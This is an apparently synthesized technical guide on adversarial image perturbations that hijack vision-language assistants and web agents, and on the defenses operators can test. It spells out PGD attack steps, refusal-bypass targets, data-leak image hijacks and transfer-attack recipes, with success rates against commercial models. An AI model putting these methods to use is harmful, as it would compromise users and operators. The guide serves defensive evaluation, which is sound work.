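# Cleaning and screening adversarially perturbed images before a multimodal assistant reads them

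## How perturbed images steer an assistant, and where a defense can sit

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text, which other software may turn into actions. Chat assistants use VLMs to describe photographs and read documents. Web agents, which carry out browser tasks for a user, use them to choose the next click from a screenshot. Many of the images come from strangers, who can calculate small pixel changes, called adversarial perturbations, that make the model produce the output they want while the picture still looks ordinary to people. Operators can clean incoming images or block suspicious ones before the model reads them. How well this works depends a good deal on how the image is processed between the file and the model's answer.

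### From image file to answer

Suppose a seller uploads a product photo to an online shop. When an agent opens the page, the browser decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. It scales the grid to fit the layout and draws it among the other products, and the agent takes a screenshot. Preprocessing code then resizes the screenshot to dimensions the model accepts, sometimes crops it, and cuts it into small square patches. A photo that a user uploads to a chat assistant skips the page and the screenshot but goes through similar preprocessing.

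The patches go to a vision encoder, a network that turns each one into a vector of numbers. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) describes this stage for Qwen3-VL, a VLM with public weights. After the encoder, a "merger" joins each 2×2 block of patches into one visual token, which has the same format as the tokens (word pieces) of the user's text. The language model receives four sequences of visual tokens, one at its input next to the user's question and three at its early layers. It receives nothing else from the picture, and each token corresponds to a fixed region of the picture.

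In a chat, the process ends when the language model generates its text. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the further steps in an agent. The agent's software gives every clickable element a label. The model's reply contains reasoning and a phrase such as "CLICK" with a label. Pattern-matching code extracts that phrase and discards the rest, and the browser clicks whatever element currently has the label. If a shopping site reorders its products, the same label points to a different item, so an attack can control the model's words and still fail to make the browser click the intended item. Han and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only when the browser clicked the attacker's item. By that measure, the strongest earlier attack they tested succeeded in 17.4% of cases on average, and their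 own, WebMirage, in 91.9%.

### How large a perturbation may be, and who notices

Researchers limit an attack with a perturbation budget ε. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Some papers write the same budgets as whole numbers, with ε = 8 meaning 8/255.

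At a budget of 8/255, each color value may move up or down by as many as 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. At 16/255 the limit is 16 steps, or about 6%. At 64/255 it is a quarter of the range, enough to turn middle gray into dark or light gray. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, and an attacker normally alters the whole picture.

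Sources disagree about how visible these perturbations are, at least at smaller budgets. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, altered one product photo among five by at most 8/255 and raised the rate at which shopping agents chose that product from 20% to 83.7%. They judged that people would either miss such a change or take the photo for a poor-quality one. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that an 8/255 perturbation scored 0.067 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. That is close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and far above the 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG re-encode. The perturbation was visible on close inspection in a minority of images.

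Tests with people disagree more sharply on how visible perturbations are. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 participants spotted most perturbed images from 4/255 upward and more than 80% of them at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who knew what to look for flagged only 27.4% at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The set-ups probably explain much of the gap, since the 330 participants first saw labeled examples and then saw clean and altered versions of the same small bird photos in one session. The kind of attack also matters. When participants in the 2026 study compared four attacks, all at 16/255, they picked out 84% of the images from one and about 30% of those from another. *VIP* (2025), on hiding image content from VLMs, also found perturbations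 more visible in flat, uniform regions.

Defenders should not rely on users to notice perturbations of 8/255 or 16/255. Even people who notice something may dismiss it as an "innocuous imaging artifact", as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put it in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. A 64/255 perturbation adds heavy visible noise, and it may not help the attacker much more than a smaller one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested an attack on captions with budgets from 2/255 to 64/255 and found that image quality kept falling as the budget grew, while the attack's effect leveled off.

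Within the less visible range, a larger budget helps the attacker. On retail sites, WebMirage succeeded in 73.2% of cases with a budget of 8/255, 93.8% with 16/255, and 98.9% with 32/255. Because the budget limits the change to each pixel, controlling a larger area also helps. With the budget held constant, success was 62.8% when the altered photo filled 2% of the screenshot and 97.4% when it filled 10%.

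### How an attacker computes the perturbation

Random noise within these budgets rarely does anything useful for an attacker. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the benchmark attack on image classifiers. It relies on the fact that anyone who holds a model's weights can calculate, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly makes a given output more or less likely. The attacker proceeds as follows:

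1. Choose the output to bring about, and define a loss: a number that falls as that output becomes more likely.
2. Run the image through the model and compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of each pixel value on it.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 1. This is the "projection".
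5. Repeat, often a hundred times or more, then round the values to whole brightness steps.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ),

where L is the loss, α the step size and Π the projection. Mądry and colleagues wrote a plus sign, because they were pushing a classifier away from the right answer. The minus sign pulls the model toward an answer of the attacker's choosing.

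Only the first step depends on the attacker's goal. For a false caption, the loss measures how improbable each word of that caption is under the model, given the words before it. To get past a refusal, the attacker uses an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" as the target text. To make an assistant refuse a harmless question, the attacker would use a refusal as the target. To make an agent click, Han and colleagues applied the loss only to the tokens that the agent's pattern-matching code keeps, which cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised success from 70.4% to 91.9%.

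An attacker can compute the loss without using output text. Zhang and colleagues pushed each visual token of one photograph toward the token at the same position in another, so that Qwen3-VL described a dog as a cat even when the question was reworded. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows a tank that a VLM captions as an ambulance after an attack on the vision encoder alone. Attacking only the encoder is convenient because many systems share a public one. Seip and Hein maximized the share of the model's attention (the weights by which it draws on different parts of its input) that fell on their product photo.

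PGD needs gradients through every operation between the pixels and the loss. Ordinary image-library code for resizing doesn't supply them, so Han and colleagues rewrote the resizing and patch-cutting to be differentiable. An attacker who knows of a defense can try to rewrite it in the same way, so a defense that stops ready-made perturbed images may still fail against that attacker.

### Image hijacks

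In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) gave the clearest early demonstration that one procedure can produce images for many different attacks. They considered a personal assistant that reads a user's private data, takes in untrusted images and acts through software commands. For the experiments, they attacked LLaVA, an open VLM, with full access to its weights. One kind of image made the model print a fixed sentence directing the user to a malware site. Another made it wrap the user's text in a command that would email that text to the attacker. A third overrode the model's safety training, and a fourth made it answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

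| Budget | Fixed sentence | Leaked text | Safety override | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 70% |

For the fixed sentence and the leak, the attackers optimized each image over a large set of ordinary user instructions, and it then worked on 1,000 requests that had played no part in the optimization. The false fact was much harder, since the model had to give consistent answers to questions such as which river runs beside the tower. (That column rests on 20 test questions, so one answer is worth five points.)

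The sudden drop below 4/255 is specific to this attack and this model, not a general safety margin. At 2/255, Zhang and colleagues got Qwen3-VL to confirm an object that was not in the picture for 35.0% of image pairs. Bailey and colleagues' fixed-sentence images failed completely on a VLM that was not used in the optimization, but newer attacks computed on public models also work on commercial ones.

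### Where a defense can sit

An operator who cannot change the model still controls the pixels until they enter the vision encoder. The defense that takes the least computation is to transform every image with a simple operation such as JPEG compression or resizing, in the hope of disturbing the attacker's carefully chosen values. A more elaborate defense is to purify the image by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Both methods alter every image, so ordinary users lose detail. The remaining option is a detector, which scores each image and blocks it if the score is too high. It leaves accepted images unchanged, which preserves their detail but gives no protection against an attack it misses.

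The operator of a web agent also has to decide whether to treat the individual images on a page or the finished screenshot. Han and colleagues applied their test defenses to each product image, including harmless ones. Treating the screenshot would be simpler, but it would also degrade the small text that the agent has to read. Checks after the model cannot replace treating the images. WebGuard rates the risk of a proposed action before the browser carries it out, but WebMirage's success rate was 91.9% with WebGuard, the same as with no defense, because clicking on a product is not a risky action.

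Another defense, training a robust encoder, changes the model's own weights, typically through the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which trains the model on perturbed images. This requires access to the weights and a compute-intensive training run, whereas a component in front of the model requires neither.

### How to read the scores

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that achieve the attacker's aim, so it depends on how strictly a paper defines that aim. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the false object in 80.6% of Zhang and colleagues' image pairs. The success rate was 38.2% under their strict definition, which also required the model to name the false object as the main one and deny the real one.

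Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model, with its defense, still answers correctly. Clean accuracy loss is the accuracy, in percentage points, that a defense loses on unattacked images. The 2025 paper with the 330 participants reports both for adversarial training. An ordinary classifier of small images was right on 91.7% of clean images and on none attacked at a budget of 8/255. A version with standard adversarial training reached 28.4% robust accuracy at that budget but only 74.4% accuracy on clean images, a clean accuracy loss of 17.3 points.

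Attack success and robust accuracy need not add up to 100%, because a foiled attack can still leave a wrong answer. A low attack success rate therefore means little by itself, since a defense that blanked out every image would bring it to zero. When Han and colleagues added strong random noise to the product images, attack success fell from 91.9% to 45.7%, but accuracy on unattacked tasks also fell, from 100% to 58.5%. That 41.5-point drop somewhat overstates the harm done by the defense, because they kept only tasks that the agent had completed without it, so accuracy could only go down.

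Judging a detector requires two figures. The true positive rate is the share of perturbed images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal images that it flags by mistake. In the 2026 test at 16/255, human inspectors caught 42% of the perturbed images and recognized 98% of the clean ones, so their true positive rate was 42% and their false positive rate 2%. If one image in 10,000 were perturbed, a detector with those rates would catch 42 of the 100 attacks in a million images and raise about 20,000 false alarms. Adjusting the threshold to catch more attacks also raises more false alarms, so a true positive rate without the matching false positive rate is almost useless for judging whether a detector is fit for use.

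## Deciding which attackers to defend against

An attack success rate applies only to the kind of attacker tested, and a defense built for the strongest possible attacker may burden ordinary users more than the risk justifies. An operator therefore has to decide early which attackers to defend against, starting with what they can access and know.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker may control every pixel of an image uploaded to a chat assistant. The attacker is sometimes the user who uploads it, for example to get past the assistant's refusals. In other cases, the user is a victim who saved an altered picture from a website and asked about it.

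An attacker on a web page usually controls less. Han and colleagues assumed a seller who supplies one product photo but cannot edit the page's code, add text instructions or influence the user's request. The seller finalizes the photo in advance, without knowing where it will appear, which products will surround it or which label the agent's software will give it.

These limits did surprisingly little to protect the agents. Han and colleagues optimized each photo over many simulated pages, varying its position and the items around it. When the real page differed from those simulations, the attack's success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points on retail, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points on home-service sites. Rewording the user's request lowered the rate from 94.1% to 89.8% on average. One of the agents, SeeAct, selected the attacker's item in 90.0% of tasks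 and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. The agents rarely clicked the item when it was unrelated to the request (1.8% to 3.0% of the time), so an operator looking for odd clicks would see few.

An attacker who runs the entire website can change the text, prices and buttons as well as the images, so cleaning the images would block only one of many options. Han and colleagues left WebInject, an earlier attack, out of their comparison because it perturbs the whole rendered page.

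### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights, which PGD requires. An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbed image on another model, called a surrogate, and hoping that it also works on the target.

Attackers also differ in whether they know the defense. A gray-box attacker knows the model but not the defense. Han and colleagues tested JPEG compression under this assumption, and their ready-made photos still succeeded in 75.2% of cases. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and optimizes the image against it, typically by passing the image through the defense at every step of PGD. A transfer attacker can also be adaptive, because they can put JPEG compression in front of a surrogate model.

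It is safer to assume that attackers know the defense. Only a few transformations are common, and most come with standard image libraries. An attacker who is unsure which one an operator uses can optimize a single image against several. A gray-box test is still worth running first, since a defense that fails it needs no further study.

### How far attacks travel between open models

An attacker may not need the target model's exact weights if attacks transfer well from other models. Han and colleagues optimized photos on one open model and tested them unchanged on others. Between closely related models, which largely share a vision encoder and preprocessing code, success ranged from 81.2% to 93.5%. For example, photos optimized on Phi-3 Vision worked in 88.3% of cases on its successor, Phi-3.5 Vision. Between model families, success ranged from 4.5% (Phi-3 Vision to LLaVA-1.5) to 23.8% (LLaVA-1.5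 to OpenFlamingo).

Many of the attacks that failed on a second model came close to working. Han and colleagues also measured how probable the attacker's command became under the second model. Converted to a geometric average per token, the probability rose from about 28% to 41% when photos altered to attack Phi-3 Vision were shown to LLaVA-1.5, an unrelated model. That was usually not enough to make LLaVA-1.5 click. Within the MiniCPM family, the probability rose from about 29% to 89%.

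Researchers have proposed several reasons why attacks transfer poorly. In *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that an image optimized on one model and one prompt overfits to them and so fails elsewhere. *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives two causes for attacks on the vision encoder. Different models attend to different regions of the same picture, and a model may spread one object over several overlapping tokens, so some of them presumably still carry the object after an attack has corrupted the rest. Each paper uses its explanation to design attacks that transfer better, so today's transfer rates may not hold.

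### Transfer to commercial models

The best-known transfer attacks on commercial models aim for less than a click. In M-Attack-V2, the attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, the attacker chooses a second picture and alters the first until an assistant describes something like the second. The surrogates are four public CLIP encoders, which their developers trained to match images with captions. At each step, the attack proceeds as follows:

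1. Take ten random crops of the image and compute the gradient that brings each crop's features closer to those of the target picture.
2. Do the same, with less weight, for two other pictures that resemble the target.
3. Average the gradients, combine them with those of earlier steps, and update the image within the budget.

Averaging gradients over crops matters because these encoders divide an image along a fixed grid, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Once two crops overlap by less than about 80%, their gradients have almost nothing in common, and a direction computed from one does not carry over to the other.

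The version of February 2026 reports success rates of 100% on GPT-5, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Claude 4.0, all at 16/255. A later revision adds newer models:

| Model | 100 image pairs | 100 pairs, two more surrogates | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 83% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | not tested |
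| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 99% | 88% |

An attack succeeds here if it makes the assistant give a wrong description that matches the target picture, even fairly loosely. A language model scores the match from 0 to 1, and 0.3 is enough to count. Another group used the same threshold with a scoring guide that describes scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related theme but not highly similar". Under a stricter measure, which requires the description to match every keyword that people had written for the target picture, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 30% of images with GPT-5, 22% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4% with Claude 4.0.

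An attacker who can change how an assistant describes an image may still fail to control what the assistant does. VWA-Adv, one of the attacks that Han and colleagues used for comparison, steers a caption or the model's stated reasoning toward the attacker's item. Even with white-box access, it produced the intended click in only 8.9% to 15.6% of cases. But a wrong description can do harm without any click if an assistant screens uploads for weapons or summarizes a picture for someone who cannot see it.

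The newer results also show that a model's resistance is a poor guide to its successor's. Claude 4.0 was the hardest target of its generation and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is among the easiest, while OpenAI's models became relatively harder to attack. The comparison is rough because different language models judged the two generations. The samples are also small, and separate runs on GPT-6 Luna at the same budget gave 58% and 76%.

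A low transfer rate may also reflect a poor choice of surrogates. Attacks built on a pair of encoders that both used 32-pixel patches succeeded on Claude 3.7 70% of the time, while attacks built on pairs that shared a different patch size succeeded between 5% and 16% of the time. Someone who had tried only the other pairs would have concluded that Claude 3.7 was robust.

Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, dropped the limit on pixel changes. Their attack, Progressive Semantic Infusion, adds some noise to the original picture, then removes it with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, it uses three CLIP encoders to push part of the picture toward the target's features. It also reuses noise computed from the original so that the result still resembles it. The reasoning is that the surrogate and target models have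 both learned from natural images, so a change that looks natural is more likely to affect both in the same way.

The attackers had no access to the target models, not even for test queries. Their success rates, again with the 0.3 threshold, were 78.6% on GPT-5, 75.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 81.4% on Grok-4 and 21.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Yao and colleagues excluded replies that mentioned artifacts, overlays or tampering, the GPT-5 rate fell to 62.8%. The set-ups differ too much to show which of the two attacks is stronger. For example, Yao and colleagues measured 73.8% for the original M-Attack on GPT-5, while the paper on its successor reported 98%.

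### Open-weight and closed models

An operator who builds on an open-weight model should assume a white-box attacker, because anyone can download the weights and run PGD on them without touching the operator's system. Fine-tuning the model on private data is unlikely to help much, since WebMirage photos kept more than 80% of their success on closely related models. The attacker also doesn't need to know exactly which model is in use, because many products use models from a few families and an attacker can optimize one image against several of them.

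There is a reasonable case for assuming a weaker attacker when the model is closed. The attacker has no gradients, and in the only evidence above on transferring a precise action, the success rate between unrelated model families was below 25%. Planning for a white-box attacker could also push an operator toward a heavier defense, with a larger loss of clean accuracy, than the real threat requires. An operator who rents a closed model also lacks the weights, so they cannot run a white-box test on it.

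However, even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker who reaches many people. If 1,000 agents that would otherwise have chosen another product see the photo, a 4.5% rate still redirects about 45 of them. An attacker can also try dozens of images on the public version of an assistant and use only those that work. Transfer attacks also improve quickly, often without any change to the model. On GPT-6 Luna, M-Attack had a 24% success rate and M-Attack-V2 had 76%. A light version of M-Attack-V2 took only about 24 seconds per image on a single consumer graphics card.

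On balance, the operator of a closed model should run two tests. One is an adaptive transfer attack on the real product, computed on several surrogate models with different patch sizes. The other is an adaptive white-box attack on an open model behind the same defense. The second test provides little evidence about the closed model, but it shows whether the defense removes perturbations or only disrupts those computed without taking the defense into account.

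### Choosing a perturbation budget

Researchers have tested most defenses at perturbation budgets of 8/255 or less. That range suits an attacker whose image has to pass for an untouched photograph, but many attackers don't have that constraint. A user trying to get past a chat assistant's refusals doesn't need to hide the noise from anyone. A browsing agent's user may never look at the page, although a seller who perturbs a product photo still wants it to pass the shop's checks and appeal to human customers. An attacker who only needs the image to stay recognizable can use a perturbation of 64/255.

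How much an attacker gains from a larger perturbation budget depends on the target model and the attacker's aim. In one series of tests, M-Attack-V2's success rate against the three GPT-6 models was 13% to 20% at 4/255, 44% to 51% at 8/255 and 58% to 68% at 16/255. Against Grok 4.7, it was 57% at 4/255 and 98% at 8/255. Attacks with difficult aims, such as Bailey and colleagues' false fact about the Eiffel Tower, keep succeeding more often as the budget grows to 64/255. A defense that looks sufficient at 8/255 may therefore have been tested only against attacks too weak to achieve their aim even without a defense.

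The pixel budget is also a poor measure of what people see, as the tests with human participants showed. The attack by Yao and colleagues has no pixel limit, yet by LPIPS it changed the picture slightly less visibly than M-Attack did at 16/255 (0.192 against 0.209). Testing only attacks with pixel budgets would miss it, so operators should include at least one attack without a pixel limit and report results at several budgets for the others.

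### Attackers to test for each product

There is the least evidence about assistants that read documents, because none of the transfer tests above used documents. Perturbations should be easier to see on white pages, as in other flat areas, but an attacker can avoid this by altering a photograph or chart inside the document. Unfamiliar kinds of image are not necessarily harder to attack. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against Claude 3.7 on 83% of chest X-rays, compared with 67% of ordinary photographs.

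In the table, "white-box" and "transfer" both refer to adaptive attackers, who optimize the image against the operator's defense.

| Product | What the attacker controls | If the model is open-weight | If the model is closed | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat upload | The whole image | White-box, aimed at fixed sentences and refusals | Transfer from several encoders, aimed at false descriptions | 8/255 and 16/255 if the user is the victim; up to 64/255 if the user is the attacker |
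| Browsing agent | One photo, in an unknown position | White-box, optimized over many page layouts and scored by executed clicks | Transfer from several model families, scored by executed clicks | 8/255 to 32/255 |
| Document reader | An embedded picture or a whole scanned page | White-box, aimed at false readings and fixed sentences | Transfer from several encoders, aimed at false readings | 8/255 and 16/255 if people read the document; up to 64/255 if nobody does |

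## Re-encoding, resizing and adding noise

Researchers first tried simple transformations on image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. These transformations included saving an image as a JPEG, blurring it and adding a little random noise. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy found in 2016 that JPEG compression often restored a classifier's correct answer when the perturbation was small, but less reliably as the perturbation grew. Das and colleagues (2017) built a defense around JPEG. Guo and colleagues (2018) compared JPEG with cropping, bit-depth reduction and other operations, and Xie and colleagues (2018) introduced random resizing with padding. The success rates they reported are out of date because both the models and the attacks have changed, but people still apply the same operations to images before a VLM reads them.

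### What JPEG does to a perturbation

The designers of JPEG wanted to discard detail that people barely notice. A perturbation with a small budget hides in much the same kind of detail, so compression looks like a natural way to get rid of it. The encoder works as follows:

1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two color channels, usually halving the resolution of the color channels.
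2. Cut each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels.
3. Apply a cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 pixel values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone through gentle gradients to a fine checkerboard.
4. Divide each coefficient by a number called the quantization step, and round the result to the nearest whole number.
5. Store the rounded numbers compactly.

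In symbols, step 3 is

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16],

where f(x,y) is a pixel value minus 128, u and v run from 0 to 7 and set how fine the pattern is in each direction, and C is 1/√2 at 0 and 1 elsewhere. The decoder multiplies each stored number by its step and reverses the transform. Nearly all the loss comes from the rounding and the reduced color resolution. Finer patterns generally get larger steps. With the tables that most software uses, the steps for brightness run from 5 to 61 at quality 75, and a lower quality setting makes them larger.

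Suppose a coefficient is 34 in the clean image and its step is 16. The encoder computes 34/16 = 2.125 and stores 2, which the decoder turns into 32. If a perturbation adds 5, the encoder computes 39/16 = 2.44 and again stores 2, so the perturbation is gone. If it adds 7, the encoder computes 41/16 = 2.56 and stores 3, which the decoder turns into 48, so the attacker's change of 7 becomes a change of 16.

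The general condition follows from the rounding. Let c be the clean coefficient, q the step, k the whole number nearest to c/q, and r = c − kq the remainder. JPEG removes a perturbation d of that coefficient exactly when c + d still rounds to k, which means

−q/2 − r ≤ d < q/2 − r.

In the example r is 2, so any change from −10 up to just under 6 disappears. A change as large as the step q always survives. If the remainders are spread evenly, a smaller change survives with probability |d|/q, and the decoded coefficient then moves by a full q. In that case the average movement is still d, so JPEG concentrates the perturbation in fewer coefficients without weakening it on average.

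JPEG does better on the finest patterns. In ordinary photographs most of those coefficients are close to zero, so r is small and any change below half a step vanishes. How much of an attack this removes depends on how the attacker distributes the change over the 64 patterns. Suppose the attacker changes every pixel in a block of a gray image by the full 16/255. If the change is spread evenly over the patterns, each coefficient moves by 16, and those near zero with steps above 32 return to zero. If it is all concentrated in one pattern, that coefficient can move by more than 100, which no brightness step at quality 75 can erase. Attacks optimized through JPEG can find such concentrated perturbations, and some other attacks produce them by accident.

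### Fewer colors, blur, noise and random resizing

Bit-depth reduction applies the same kind of rounding directly to pixel values. With 3 bits per color, only 8 levels remain, about 36 brightness steps apart. A change of 8 steps disappears unless it pushes the value past the midpoint between two levels. If values are spread evenly, roughly 22% of them cross a midpoint and jump by 36 steps. The rounding also causes visible bands in skies and other smooth areas.

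A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood. This cancels most of a perturbation that changes sign from one pixel to the next, but not one that keeps the same sign over a wider area. A median filter takes the middle value of the neighborhood instead of the average, which removes isolated specks and keeps edges sharper.

An operator can also add noise, which means adding a random number to every pixel value. This leaves the perturbation in place, so it helps only if the noise disrupts the attack more than it degrades the picture. That is unlikely when the noise is no stronger than the perturbation. A perturbation works because many thousands of tiny changes all push the model's output the same way, whereas random changes push it both ways and largely cancel out. Noise strong enough to disrupt the attack also hides detail that the model needs.

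Random resizing with padding scales the image to a random size and places it at a random position on a slightly larger blank canvas. This changes how the image lines up with the vision encoder's grid of patches, so it should disrupt a perturbation computed for a single alignment. It is less promising against WebMirage and M-Attack-V2, which already optimize over many positions or crops. Ordinary preprocessing also resizes most images, so a working attack is usually one that still works after being resized once.

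### Results against attackers who ignored the defense

The results below come from attackers who did not optimize against the transformation, so they show each defense at its best. Han and colleagues applied four versions to every product image on a shopping page, with the attacker's budget fixed at 16/255:

| Defense | Attack success rate | Accuracy on unattacked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
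| JPEG, quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 82.5% | 100% |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Random noise up to 16/255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |

Blur was the only one of the four that didn't reduce accuracy, and it stopped about one attack in ten. JPEG stopped more but lowered accuracy by 10.7 points. That loss is hard to explain, since people rarely notice compression at quality 75 and shop photos are usually JPEGs already. Only the stronger noise halved the attacks' success rate, but it lowered accuracy far too much for a shopping assistant. None of the four would make the agent safe to use on pages with hostile photos.

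JPEG did even less against M-Attack-V2, the transfer attack that makes an assistant describe a different picture. At quality 75, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Claude 3.7 it rose from 67% to 68%, a difference of one image in 100. On the strict measure, which requires every keyword of the target picture, success on GPT-4o fell from 40% to 20%. JPEG removed some of the false detail, but the assistant still usually described the wrong picture. These are older models, and newer ones may react differently.

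Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. Their attack, PRAF-Attack, has the same goal as M-Attack-V2 but differs from it in two main ways. It first matches a version of the target picture reduced to 56×56 pixels, then one at 112×112, then one at 224×224. It also matches features from the middle layers of the surrogate encoders, not just the last. Both changes are based on the idea that broad shapes transfer to other models better than fine texture does. Broad shapes should also survive compression better.

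Wang and colleagues tested six attacks on 1,000 image pairs and four open models. They counted an attack as successful if a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5, a stricter threshold than the 0.3 in the M-Attack-V2 tests. They do not state the JPEG quality. The last column, calculated from their averages, gives the success rate under JPEG compression as a share of the rate without it.

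| Attack | No defense | JPEG | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 25.5% | 20.8% | 82% |
| M-Attack | 60.7% | 40.8% | 67% |
| FOA-Attack | 64.5% | 44.7% | 69% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 77.6% | 58.2% | 75% |
| MPCAttack | 81.8% | 67.8% | 83% |
| PRAF-Attack | 88.6% | 70.1% | 79% |

Wang and colleagues attribute PRAF-Attack's resilience to its emphasis on broad structure. The table only partly supports that explanation, because MPCAttack, which lacks the coarse-to-fine matching, kept a larger share of its success. PRAF-Attack leads under JPEG mostly because it starts from a higher success rate. The table does show that an operator cannot count on JPEG to stop even half of the attacks from any of these methods. Diffusion purification, which Wang and colleagues also tested, lowered all six rates further.

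The effect of JPEG compression also depends heavily on the model that reads the image. PRAF-Attack's success rate fell by 27.5 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 86.0% to 58.5%) but by only 7.4 points on LLaVA-1.6-13B (from 88.6% to 81.2%). The other five attacks also lost less on LLaVA than on Qwen. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, the same type as most of the surrogates, so the attacks may have been strong enough against it to still work after compression weakened them. An operator should test a transformation on the model it will protect, since a good result on another model may not carry over.

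### Comparing answers from several views

A single altered copy may or may not break the attack. Some defenses therefore show the model several altered copies and combine its answers. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024) introduced SmoothVLM, which is meant for adversarial patches, conspicuous areas that cover only part of a picture. It works as follows:

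1. Make N copies of the image and randomly mask some of the pixels in each.
2. Have the VLM answer once for each copy.
3. Check every answer for signs that it follows the attacker's instruction, and take a majority vote on whether the image contains an attack.
4. Return a randomly chosen answer from the majority side.

If copies of an image escape the attack independently, a majority vote improves on a single copy only when each copy is more likely than not to escape. Suppose there are nine copies and each escapes with probability 0.7. At least five then escape with probability 0.90. If each escapes with probability 0.4, the vote is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. Real copies are not independent, because they all contain parts of the same perturbation. A patch may lose its effect when the mask falls on it, but a perturbation that covers the whole image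 leaves traces in every copy.

Step 3 also requires a check that can recognize a hijacked answer. This is feasible when the attacker wants the assistant to output a fixed sentence or a link, and much harder when the attacker wants a plausible but false description, since nothing in the answer looks out of place.

*Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the partial views as hints instead of votes. Its method, DPS, takes three crops of the image: one from the center, one from a random place, and one around the main objects, which the VLM identifies. The model describes each crop and answers the user's question from it. It then gives a final answer based on the full image and a summary of the earlier answers. Zhou and colleagues reason that a model is less confident about attacked images. In their examples, an irrelevant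 hint such as "There is a bird" changed the model's answer about an attacked picture but not about a clean one. Hints from the crops should therefore correct answers about attacked images without changing answers about clean ones.

Most of their test images carry misleading words that anyone can read, which is a different problem. One set, however, contains pixel perturbations that push a model into answering harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues kept only images that worked on the undefended model, so every rate starts from 100%:

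| Defense | Qwen-VL-Plus | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini-1.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothVLM, 10 copies | 61% | 39% | 23% |
| Warning in the prompt | 27% | 60% | 35% |
| Caption replaces the image if the first answer looks harmful | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| DPS | 19% | 4% | 10% |
| DPS plus a text-only safety check | 2% | 4% | 6% |

DPS clearly beats SmoothVLM here, but the crops account for only part of the improvement. For these tests, Zhou and colleagues also told the model to consider whether someone was leading it into harmful topics. On Qwen-VL-Plus, a warning without crops lowered the rate to 27%, close to the 19% for DPS. The text-only check helps because harmful answers are easy to recognize as text, but it would not catch a wrong product choice or a false caption.

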